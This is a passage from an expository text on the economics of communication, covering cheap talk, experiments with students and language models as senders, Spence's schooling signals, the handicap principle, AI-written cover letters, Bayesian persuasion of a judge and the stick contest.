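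*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a gentler test, which considers only the speaker with the lowest x, whom listeners have the least reason to suspect of exaggerating. An equilibrium fails if this speaker would rather prove their x. An engineer whose repair needs nothing would like 0.05 and would get 0 by proving it, which is 0.05 from her ideal. She would end up 0.45 away with babbling and 0.15 away with two reports, so in both cases she would rather prove it. With three reports she gets 0.067, which is closer to her ideal than 0. Only the most informative equilibrium passes, and the paper shows that this holds generally under a common technical condition. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Kartik and Sobel, 2010) typically selects the same equilibrium by a different argument, which also predicts that speakers will inflate their language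 and use only relatively high messages.

### When an unreliable messenger helps

How much a speaker can convey depends on the channel as well as the bias, and a worse channel sometimes conveys more. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with an idea from the economist Roger Myerson. A speaker is strong or weak with equal probability. A listener who recognises a strong speaker takes an action worth 3 to both. A listener who recognises a weak speaker takes an action worth 3 to the listener but −1 to the speaker. A weak speaker who is mistaken for a strong one gets 1. The listener can also take a safe action, which is worth 2 to both whether the speaker is strong or weak.

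If only strong speakers announced themselves, the listener could identify the weak ones by their silence, so weak speakers would make the same announcement. It would then carry no information, and the listener would always play safe. Communication becomes possible if the speaker's only message is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. When no pigeon arrives, the speaker may be weak, or strong with a lost pigeon, and the safe action is still as good as any other. Weak speakers can therefore stay silent and get 2, rather than send a pigeon and average 1.5. Strong speakers send theirs and average 2.5. The speaker and the listener each average 2.25, compared with 2 when the channel is perfect. In the engineer's game, too, adding the right amount of noise improves on direct talk for almost every bias below 1/4.

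### Tests with people

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, the speaker saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a number to the listener. A speaker who wanted to be vague could have the computer pick the message at random from a set such as 5, 7 and 9. The listener then chose an action from 1 to 9. Listeners earned up to 110 points for matching the secret number, while speakers did best if the action exceeded it by a gap, d, that both players knew. The computer reassigned roles each round, and no two students played each other twice.

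With a gap of 0.5, the theory allows complete honesty, because the secret numbers are 2 apart and even the smallest lie would overshoot what the speaker wants. With a gap of 1.2, speakers can convey only whether the number is above 3. With a gap of 2, they can convey only whether it is above 1, and with a gap of 4 babbling is the only equilibrium. The table gives the correlations in the most informative equilibrium, then those that Cai and Wang observed.

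| Gap d | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 → 0.39 | 0 → 0.54 | 0 → 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, every correlation falls as the gap grows. But at the three larger gaps, speakers revealed more than the theory allows, and listeners relied more on what they heard. Economists call this over-communication, and it didn't always improve decisions. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, actions matched the secret number slightly less well than in equilibrium, partly because honest speakers met suspicious listeners and exaggerating speakers met trusting ones.

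When the gap was largest, speakers sent a 9 in 332 of the 580 rounds, which is broadly consistent with Kartik and Sobel's argument about inflated language. The secret number averaged 6.0 after a 9 and 2.9 after a 1, whereas it would have averaged about 5 after any message if the messages had been babble. Listeners were therefore right to pay attention, but they relied on the messages too much, choosing 6.6 on average after a 9. They earned 65.8 points per round, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Speakers earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in the babbling equilibrium.

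Cai and Wang also calculated how many points per round speakers and listeners could expect from different strategies in a 31-round session at this gap. A speaker who always told the truth could expect 22.8, and one who made the best use of the listeners' actual behaviour could expect 50.3. A listener who believed every message could expect 58.2, and one who judged correctly how far to trust each message could expect 76.6.

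Other experiments give similar results. Blume and colleagues describe a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers who knew an asset's quality could make unverifiable claims about it. The sellers' interests conflicted so sharply with the buyers' that the claims should have had no effect, but buyers often believed them and paid too much. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found over-communication among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five secret numbers.

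### Why people reveal and believe too much

Deference to experts doesn't seem to explain over-communication, which continued when Cai and Wang made speakers less expert by sometimes telling them the wrong number. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either. Over 31 rounds at the largest gap, the students showed no clear movement towards babbling. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, participants had more rounds and could see how other speakers had behaved, and they did become less open and less gullible. But in one of its games, a pattern of talk that no equilibrium allows persisted in the last five of 40 rounds.

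Cai and Wang favour the explanation that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes it. A slightly more sophisticated speaker names the action they want, saying 7 when the secret number is 3 and the gap is 4, and the corresponding listener subtracts the exaggeration. A speaker who expects this always says 9, and a listener who expects that ignores the message and chooses 5. As in the Rational Speech Acts framework, the reasoning starts from the literal meaning of the words, and if it stops early, the message still conveys some of that meaning.

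Of the 32 students in the long session, Cai and Wang classified two as truthful speakers, eight as simple exaggerators, ten as speakers who always say 9, and four as speakers who responded best to the listeners' actual behaviour. The other eight fitted no type. This mixture reproduces the observed correlations well if those eight were honest or trusting half the time and acted at random the other half. If they exaggerated or discounted instead of acting at random, it predicts far too much communication, so the good fit depends partly on an assumption about the unclassified students.

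Random error is another possible explanation. In a quantal response equilibrium, players predict each other's behaviour correctly but choose by the softmax rule, so they make mistakes, especially ones that lose them few points. Fitted to the same session, this model gives a correlation of 0.33 between secret number and message without assuming that anyone is naive. The actual correlation was 0.38. But the model also predicts that speakers would earn 23.5 points per round, and they earned 37.4.

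Some speakers may also dislike lying. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked speakers' eyes in a similar game and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which could indicate guilt or mental effort. Daniel Wood fitted a model that combined limited reasoning with a preference for telling the truth, and concluded that both mattered but limited reasoning mattered more.

### Tests with language models

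In a paper from June 2026, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave the engineer's role to eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw a state between 0 and 1, its bias and both reward rules, and sent one short message. The researchers then measured how much the messages revealed about the state, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. These averages leave out Llama 3.3, which too often ignored the required format:

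| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models over-communicated even more than the students. They typically reported the state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.04 would report a state of 0.40 as 0.44. Cai and Wang's simple exaggerator does the same. This is the best strategy against a listener who believes everything, but a listener who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

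Some of the models could produce the equilibrium reports when prompted. If told how many intervals there should be, the four reasoning models named a correct one in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The four older models never did. To check whether the models were calculating the intervals or following the hint, the researchers also asked for two more intervals than the bias allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the correct intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it may have been applying a known formula to whatever number it was given.

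The listener in this test was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages after collecting them. This procedure subtracted any regular exaggeration, so being vague could only increase the speaker's loss. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the speaker's loss is 0.014 if the listener can recover the state exactly and 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. The models' openness therefore shouldn't be read as a failure of strategy or a commitment to honesty. The models sent each message without seeing how a listener had responded to earlier ones, so the test can't show whether they would exaggerate more once a listener began to discount what they said.

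## Signals that cost something: education, cover letters and honest signalling

Rayco could not believe Sally's claim of high ability, because the claim took no effort or money and a low-ability Sally would have made it too. Rayco could believe a claim that took enough effort or money that the better job would make it worthwhile for a high-ability Sally but not for a low-ability one. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that schooling can be such a signal even if it teaches nothing useful. He had in mind people who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty.

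### Schooling as a signal

Suppose half of workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Workers know which group they belong to, but employers don't. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A unit of schooling costs a low-productivity worker 1 and a high-productivity worker 1/2, counting money, time and effort. Schooling doesn't change how much either produces.

Employers believe that anyone with at least R units of schooling produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1, so they pay wages of 2 and 1. Schooling short of R or beyond it doesn't raise the wage, so each worker chooses either R units or none. Without schooling, either type of worker gets 1. With it, a low-productivity worker gets 2 − R, and so doesn't study if R is above 1, while a high-productivity worker gets 2 − R/2, and so studies if R is below 2. Any R between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two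 groups. At R = 1.5, for example, studying would leave a low-productivity worker with 0.5 but leaves a high-productivity worker with 1.25. Employers then find that workers with schooling produce 2 and the others produce 1, which confirms their initial belief.

These workers care only about their own reward (λ = 0), and all of them would like employers to think they produce 2. Schooling is still informative because it costs low-productivity workers twice as much as high-productivity workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. But a difference in cost isn't always enough. If schooling came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would be too little to deter low-productivity workers, and three would cost any worker more than they would gain from the higher wage.

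### The price of being believed

The same market has many other equilibria. The table gives four of them, with each worker's wage after subtracting the cost of schooling:

| Who studies | Requirement R | Low-productivity worker | High-productivity worker | What employers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | nothing |
| High-productivity workers | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.45 | everything |
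| High-productivity workers | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.05 | everything |
| Everybody | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.30 | nothing |

In the first row, employers assume that workers without schooling are a mixture of both groups, and pay them 1.5. A high-productivity worker who studied would end up with 1.25, so nobody studies. In the last row, employers assume that anyone without schooling has low productivity, so everybody studies to avoid a wage of 1. Employers learn nothing from the requirement, but it can last indefinitely.

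Both groups are worse off in the two middle rows than in the first. No worker can do better by acting alone, because a high-productivity worker who skipped school would get only 1. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 adds schooling without sorting workers any better. High-productivity workers can gain from signalling if there are few of them. If they make up a fifth of the workforce, the wage without any schooling is 1.2, and a requirement of 1.1 leaves them with 1.45, though the other four fifths still lose.

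Spence conceded that sorting has some value if it puts the right people in the right jobs, a benefit his example leaves out. Rayco would gain from such sorting, because knowing Sally's ability would raise its expected gain from 1.5 to 2. A signal would therefore be worthwhile if its cost were low enough.

Employers may also set different education requirements for groups that they can tell apart. Spence imagines a market that expects 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. After subtracting the cost of schooling, high-productivity women end up with 1.05 and equally productive men with 1.45, although each unit costs them the same. Employers' experience with each group confirms the requirement they set for it, so they never correct the difference.

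### The handicap principle and its critics

Biologists face a similar puzzle in the peacock's train, which looks like a danger to its owner. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that peahens trust the train because only a healthy male could survive with such a handicap. He later generalised the idea: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model of honest signals of male quality. In this model, enlarging the signal reduces a weak male's fitness (roughly, his expected number of offspring) more than a strong male's. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most of the field accepted this.

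Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from Zahavi's view that waste itself keeps signals honest. Grafen's males invest only as much in a signal as benefits an animal in their condition, so selection favours efficiency, and signals evolve in spite of their cost. A weak male keeps his signal small because of its marginal cost, which is what he would lose by making it slightly larger. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019), in *Content, Cost and Context*, illustrate this with a $100 donation to charity, which is a serious sacrifice for a poor donor but a trivial one for a rich philanthropist.

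A signal can be honest without costing the honest signaller anything. If schooling cost Spence's high-productivity workers nothing, any requirement above 1 would still keep the others out, and nobody would waste anything. The biologist Peter Hurd made this point in 1995 for a game with two types of signaller. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extends it to signallers whose quality varies continuously. The paper derives the costs that make the signaller's best choice coincide with the listener's. These costs must rise at the right rate around that point, so that the signaller gains nothing by exaggerating slightly. But an honest signaller's total cost can be large, zero or even negative. A negative cost means that the signal benefits its sender whatever the listener does.

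The engineer who wants slightly more money than a repair needs illustrates this. Her bias b is 0.05, and she loses the square of the distance between her ideal and what the director releases. Suppose the director releases whatever share she requests but charges her 0.1 times that share. If the repair needs 0.40, her ideal is 0.45. An honest request loses her 0.0425, which is 0.0025 for missing her ideal plus a charge of 0.04. Requesting 0.45 loses her 0.045. Honesty is her best choice here, and the same charge makes it best whatever the repair needs. Now suppose the director also pays her a flat bonus of 0.1 for making any request. She gains 0.0575 if she is honest and 0.055 if she exaggerates, so the bonus turns her loss into a gain without changing which request is best.

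Every engineer here faces the same scale of charges, but those with larger repairs request more because they gain more from a larger release. Differences in benefit, as well as in cost, can therefore keep signals honest, as Penn and Számadó point out.

Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should reject the handicap principle. They cite evidence that the peacock's train does not hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster. This counts against the idea that the train is a heavy burden, but it doesn't show what a weak male would lose by growing a long one, which is the cost that matters for honesty. Their mathematics shows that honest signals can be cost-free, but not how often they are. Grafen's conclusion does follow if larger signals always cost more and the weakest males don't signal and bear no cost, and some species may meet those conditions.

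The analysis also covers only honest equilibria, but deception can last too. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of the harmless scarlet kingsnake, whose stripes resemble those of the venomous coral snake. Predators keep avoiding both as long as coral snakes are common enough.

Among people, signalling often carries a penalty only for deceivers who are caught. Barker and colleagues mention reporters who lose their jobs when their stories turn out to be unfounded. The salesperson's offer of a refund works the same way, since it costs little if the laptop suits the customer.

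### Signals that are almost impossible to fake

Some signals depend so directly on the sender's body that cheating is almost impossible. Smaldino describes a nightclub bouncer who flexes his biceps at an unruly customer, and tigers that scratch tree trunks as high as they can reach. A small tiger can't leave a high mark. Biologists call these index signals, and they can be seen as the extreme case in which the cost of cheating is infinite. The boundary between index signals and costly signals is not sharp, and Smaldino also uses the tiger to illustrate costly signalling. Spence used "index" differently, for any visible characteristic that people cannot change, such as age. Such a characteristic is hard to fake but may reveal nothing about productivity.

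A cover letter is much easier to fake than a scratch mark, but it can still be informative if only suitable applicants think writing a good one is worth the effort.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested what happened when language models removed most of that effort. They used records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Workers on the site apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short letter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

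A language model scored the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they were tailored to the job. Near-copies of a worker's other letters got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between opening a job posting and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Even this small effort was enough to make letters informative.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
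|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would raise a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a one-standard-deviation better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters and, if they got the job, were more likely to do it well. After ChatGPT, time spent was still a good predictor of success, but employers can't see it, and the letters no longer revealed it. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Letters' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well. Employers still gave better letters some weight, perhaps because they had not fully adjusted or because they valued something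 the ratings don't measure.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring with a model in which effort is easier for able workers, as schooling is in Spence's model. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability got work 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth got work 14% more often. Employers relied more on price, and able workers struggled to underbid others because they tended to have higher costs. Reputation and other visible characteristics helped little, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

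The overall losses were smaller. Wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers hired weaker workers but paid them less, and ended up slightly better off. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1%.

These figures describe a hypothetical market in which employers learn nothing from letters and AI changes nothing else. They don't show who got work after 2022. Galdin and Silbert had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from workers' prices and effort, assuming that employers learned nothing about ability from the price. The model leaves out the value of building a reputation, which is probably why it implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to get a job.

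The actual completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of the earlier rate. This fits poorly with a large shift towards weaker workers, unless AI also made those workers better at coding. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 over the same period, so simply comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of the letters.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied the same platform and found that the link between a letter's fit to the job and the employer's response weakened by 51%. They found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often workers and employers matched. This is consistent with the simulation, in which the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and the main change is in who gets the work. Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the loss could be worse in markets where employers have fewer credible signals to use instead.

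### When AI makes a signal better

The effect of AI depends on whom it helps more, just as Spence's result depends on who finds schooling easier. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's expertise, effort, help from AI and chance. If AI helps everyone about equally, or helps non-experts slightly more, evaluators find it harder to recognise the experts. If it helps experts much more, evaluators find it easier. If it helps non-experts very much more, pitches are also informative, because a poor one then suggests an expert.

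Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked evaluators to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. It also made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as background checks. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the evaluators' judgements became more accurate. A plausible reason is that these experts had struggled to express what they knew in English.

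In two field experiments described in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. The applicants received no more interview invitations. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

Evidence from research grants is harder to interpret. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, compared different proposals by the same researcher, using data from two American universities. Proposals to the National Institutes of Health with a lot of AI-written text succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than those with little, but proposals to the National Science Foundation showed no clear difference. Across a wider set of funded NIH projects, those with more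 AI text in their abstracts also produced about 5% more papers, though not clearly more highly cited ones. These are correlations, and they don't show whether reviewers can now learn less about a researcher from a proposal.

### What could replace the letter

Galdin and Silbert suggest tests that AI cannot game, or short trial jobs that let employers see the work itself. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites work by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap intermediate assessment makes it possible to screen applicants again. It also shows that the best hiring rule for an employer can still impose substantial costs on applicants after their reports have stopped improving the employer's choice. Spence's workers were in a similar position when they all studied to meet a requirement that gave employers no information about them.

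## Persuading with true evidence: the prosecutor and the stick contest

Spence's workers gained credibility through schooling, but a speaker whose evidence the listener can check may not need to make such a sacrifice. Checking rules out lies about the evidence, but the speaker still chooses which tests to run and which facts to show, and the timing of that choice matters. A prosecutor who picks a test before knowing its result can win convictions even from a judge who understands exactly what the prosecutor is doing. An arguer who looks at all the evidence first and then shows one favourable piece may leave the listener less convinced than before.

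### A test that convicts 60% of defendants

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and they assume she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty, so his λ is 0. He chooses which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows his choices, and the law requires him to report the full result.

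Without evidence, the judge acquits everybody. With a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a worse test. Suppose the test gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share q of the innocent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after this result is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The probability of guilt after a "guilty" result is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the highest false alarm rate at which the judge still convicts is q = 3/7. At that rate, out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones test "guilty", and the judge convicts all 60.

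| Evidence, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best test | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She still convicts after a "guilty" result, because acquitting would be no better. Her verdicts are correct in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the test.

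No other test gets more convictions. If some guilty defendants tested "innocent", the prosecutor could change the test to catch them, which would add convictions and make a "guilty" result more convincing. If a "guilty" result left the judge more convinced than she needed to be to convict, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent people test "guilty" and she would still convict.

A prosecutor who cares somewhat about justice may choose the same test. If he gives weight λ to the judge's reward, convicting an innocent person is worth 1 − λ to him and acquitting that person is worth λ. He still wants as many convictions as he can get when λ is below 1/2, and switches to the perfect test when λ is above 1/2.

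### The graph behind the answer

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method, a test splits one belief into several. The prosecutor's best test turns a belief of 0.3 into 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The new beliefs must average 0.3, because a listener who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. This is the only restriction, so for any set of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, there is a test that produces it.

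You can find the best split by drawing a graph with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at 0.5, then run flat. The string's path is called the concave envelope. Its height at the judge's starting belief is the highest average payoff the prosecutor can get from any test. If the starting belief is between 0 and 0.5, the best test produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping section, 0 and 0.5.

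Above a starting belief of 0.3, the string has a height of 0.6. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the height would be 0.2, and the prosecutor could still get twice as many people convicted as were guilty. If the judge already thought guilt more likely than innocence, the string would lie on the graph. She would convict without evidence, and he would not need a test.

The shape of the graph determines how much the speaker wants to reveal. If it curves upwards like a bowl, the string joins the two ends and full disclosure is best. If it is dome-shaped, the string follows the graph everywhere and revealing nothing is best. The graph is bowl-shaped for the engineer who wants slightly more money than a repair needs. Any error in the director's estimate adds to the engineer's loss, so she would gain by committing to exact honesty. A prosecutor with the same power to commit instead chooses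 a test with false alarms.

### What the prosecutor must commit to

If the prosecutor knew who was guilty but had no test to show the judge, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge would then acquit them all, just as Rayco ignores Sally when she wants the better job regardless of her ability. The prosecutor's 60 convictions therefore depend on the judge knowing how he gathered the evidence and trusting him to report it.

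Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is weaker than it looks. Suppose the prosecutor could hide a result but not forge one, and the judge knew which test he had run. If he said nothing, she would conclude that the result was "innocent", so he would gain nothing by hiding it. He would also have no reason to order further tests. After an "innocent" result the judge is certain of the defendant's innocence, and after a "guilty" result she already convicts, so more evidence could only lose him convictions. They also prove that a speaker can never do better with less commitment, so 60% is an upper limit for this prosecutor even where the assumption fails.

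Some institutions create such commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale commits itself to blurring the differences between students. A software company that offers a limited free trial lets customers see the result of the trial for themselves.

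The prosecutor must also control what evidence exists. If an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* obliges him to report testimony that may undo the effect of the test he chose. And the judge must know the test's rate of false alarms. If she wrongly thought the test was perfect, he could use one with a much higher rate and still persuade her.

### A judge who discounts the evidence

People often give new evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires, particularly when it comes from an algorithm. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a listener who moves only a fraction α of the way from the old belief to the correct new one:

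listener's belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × Bayesian belief

Their running example is an online marketplace that sends fraud warnings to merchants, some of whom take the warnings more seriously than others. The same formula applies to the judge. To bring her to 0.5 from 0.3, a "guilty" result must justify a Bayesian belief of 0.3 + 0.2/α. The prosecutor therefore needs a more accurate test for a more stubborn judge:

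| Judge's α | Bayesian belief that a "guilty" result must justify | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 53 | 23 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 31 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.25 | impossible | 0 | 0 | 70 |

As long as α stays above about 0.29, the judge's reluctance to update improves her verdicts, because it forces the prosecutor to give her better evidence. Below that, even proof of guilt leaves her belief in guilt under 0.5, so she acquits everybody.

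The prosecutor in the table knows α. Pan and colleagues ask how a prosecutor who doesn't know it could learn it from verdicts over many trials. He loses a few convictions if his test is slightly too accurate, but all of them if it is slightly too lax. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values ignores this difference, so their method instead starts with a very accurate test and relaxes it in small steps. When a "guilty" result first fails to convince the judge, the prosecutor returns to the last test that worked and continues in much smaller steps.

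His total loss over T trials, compared with that of a prosecutor who knows α from the start, then grows in proportion to log log T. Halving guarantees only that the loss grows no faster than log T. Between a thousand trials and a million, log T doubles but log log T increases by only about a third. The paper proves that no method can make the loss grow more slowly than log log T. These results assume that α stays the same from trial to trial, which might not hold if the judge noticed the steps.

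### The stick contest

An arguer who has already seen the evidence can hurt their case by presenting weak evidence. If a prosecutor's case consists of one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Samuel Barnett, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Hawkins attribute it to the juror's assumption that the prosecutor would have called a better witness if there were one.

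They devised a game, the stick contest, in which the strength of the evidence is a number. Five sticks have lengths between 1 and 9 inches, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One earns money if the judge decides the average is more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides it is less. Each may show the judge one stick. They cannot invent sticks, and the judge knows what each of them wants.

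Suppose that every length from 1 to 9 is equally likely and that the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. A literal listener assumes that the other four are typical and average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is (6 + 4 × 5)/5, or 5.2. A pragmatic listener who thinks this is the contestant's longest stick concludes that the other four lie between 1 and 6 and average 3.5. The expected average is then (6 + 4 × 3.5)/5, or only 4. Before seeing any stick, the judge considers "longer" and "shorter" equally likely. The table gives the expected average and the probability of "longer" afterwards:

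| Stick shown | Expected average, literal listener | Probability of "longer" | Expected average if this is the longest stick | Probability of "longer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | 58% | 4.0 | 4% |
| 7 | 5.4 | 66% | 4.6 | 29% |
| 8 | 5.6 | 73% | 5.2 | 59% |
| 9 | 5.8 | 80% | 5.8 | 80% |

The longest of five such sticks averages 7.67 inches, which is also the length at which the pragmatic listener's probability passes 50%, so a shorter stick leaves it below 50%. Only a 9-inch stick is just as persuasive when the listener knows it is the longest, because that knowledge rules out no lengths for the other four.

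The contestant still does best to show the longest stick, since a longer stick always leads the judge to assign a higher probability to "longer". If nobody argues for the other side, this selection helps the contestant even when the judge accounts for it. A judge who rules for whichever side seems more likely will say "longer" whenever the longest stick exceeds 7.67 inches, which happens 60% of the time. A judge who could see all five sticks would say "longer" only 50% of the time. The probability the judge assigns to "longer" still averages 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. The contestant gains, as the prosecutor does, because the verdict depends only on whether that probability is above or below a threshold.

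### An arguer who wants to persuade and to inform

Real arguers may not always show their strongest evidence. The model allows for this by adding the persuasive speaker's utility to the informative speaker's:

U(stick) = log P(true set of sticks | stick) + β × log P(goal | stick)

Both probabilities are a literal listener's, the goal is a conclusion such as "longer", and β measures how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. Unlike λ, β can be any number from 0 upwards. In the stick contest, every message is true and gives the length of exactly one stick, so the first term is the same for all five. Under the softmax rule, the chance of showing a stick is therefore proportional to P(goal | stick) raised to the power β. When β = 0, the speaker picks a stick at random, and the pragmatic listener has no reason to differ from the literal one. As β grows, the speaker becomes more likely to show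 the most persuasive stick.

A modest β is enough to make weak evidence backfire. A code implementation of the model in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* uses three sticks of different whole-number lengths from 1 to 5 inches. Four of the ten possible sets average above 3 inches, so the judge starts with a 40% probability of "longer". For a literal listener, a 4-inch stick raises that probability to 50% and a 5-inch stick raises it to 67%. With β = 2, a speaker holding sticks of 1, 4 and 5 inches shows the 4 about 35% of the time, while one holding 1, 2 and 4 shows it about 64% of the time. Showing the 4-inch stick therefore suggests that the speaker has nothing longer, and it lowers a pragmatic listener's probability from 40% to 35%. The 5-inch stick still raises it to 61%.

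### How people judged a six-inch stick

The researchers recruited 804 people online in the United States, Britain and Canada, and kept the 723 who completed the task and passed attention checks. Participants first imagined themselves as the contestants. They saw sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show first. They then became the judge, saw one stick from a new set, and moved a slider from 0 (definitely shorter) to 100 (definitely longer). The stick always favoured the contestant who showed it, but how strongly varied between participants. The weakest evidence was a 6-inch stick for "longer" or a 4-inch stick for "shorter".

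About two thirds of the participants, 485 people, had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. The weakest evidence backfired with this group, whose average answer was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. One participant explained that the blue player "would have shown a longer one if it was there". The other 238 had expected less extreme evidence, and their average answer was 50.1. An earlier run with 708 participants gave a similar result.

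A judge who was certain that a 6-inch stick was the longest would have answered about 4, so even the first group discounted the evidence much less than strict logic allows. This fits the moderate estimate of β, 2.26.

Rival explanations of the weak evidence effect leave out the speaker's motives. In an anchor-and-adjust model, people compare each piece of evidence with a reference point and shift their belief by the difference. If the reference point is neutral, favourable evidence can never backfire. If it is a "minimum acceptable strength", favourable evidence that falls short of it counts against the claim. The table compares how well these models and two versions of the pragmatic model fit the judges' answers. The last column is WAIC, a measure that penalises flexible models:

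| Model | Fit (higher is better) | WAIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and adjust, neutral reference point | −28.1 | 57.7 |
| Minimum acceptable strength | 8.2 | −13.3 |
| Pragmatic listener, same for everybody | 8.1 | −13.3 |
| Pragmatic or literal listener, depending on the participant's first answer | 12.0 | −16.4 |

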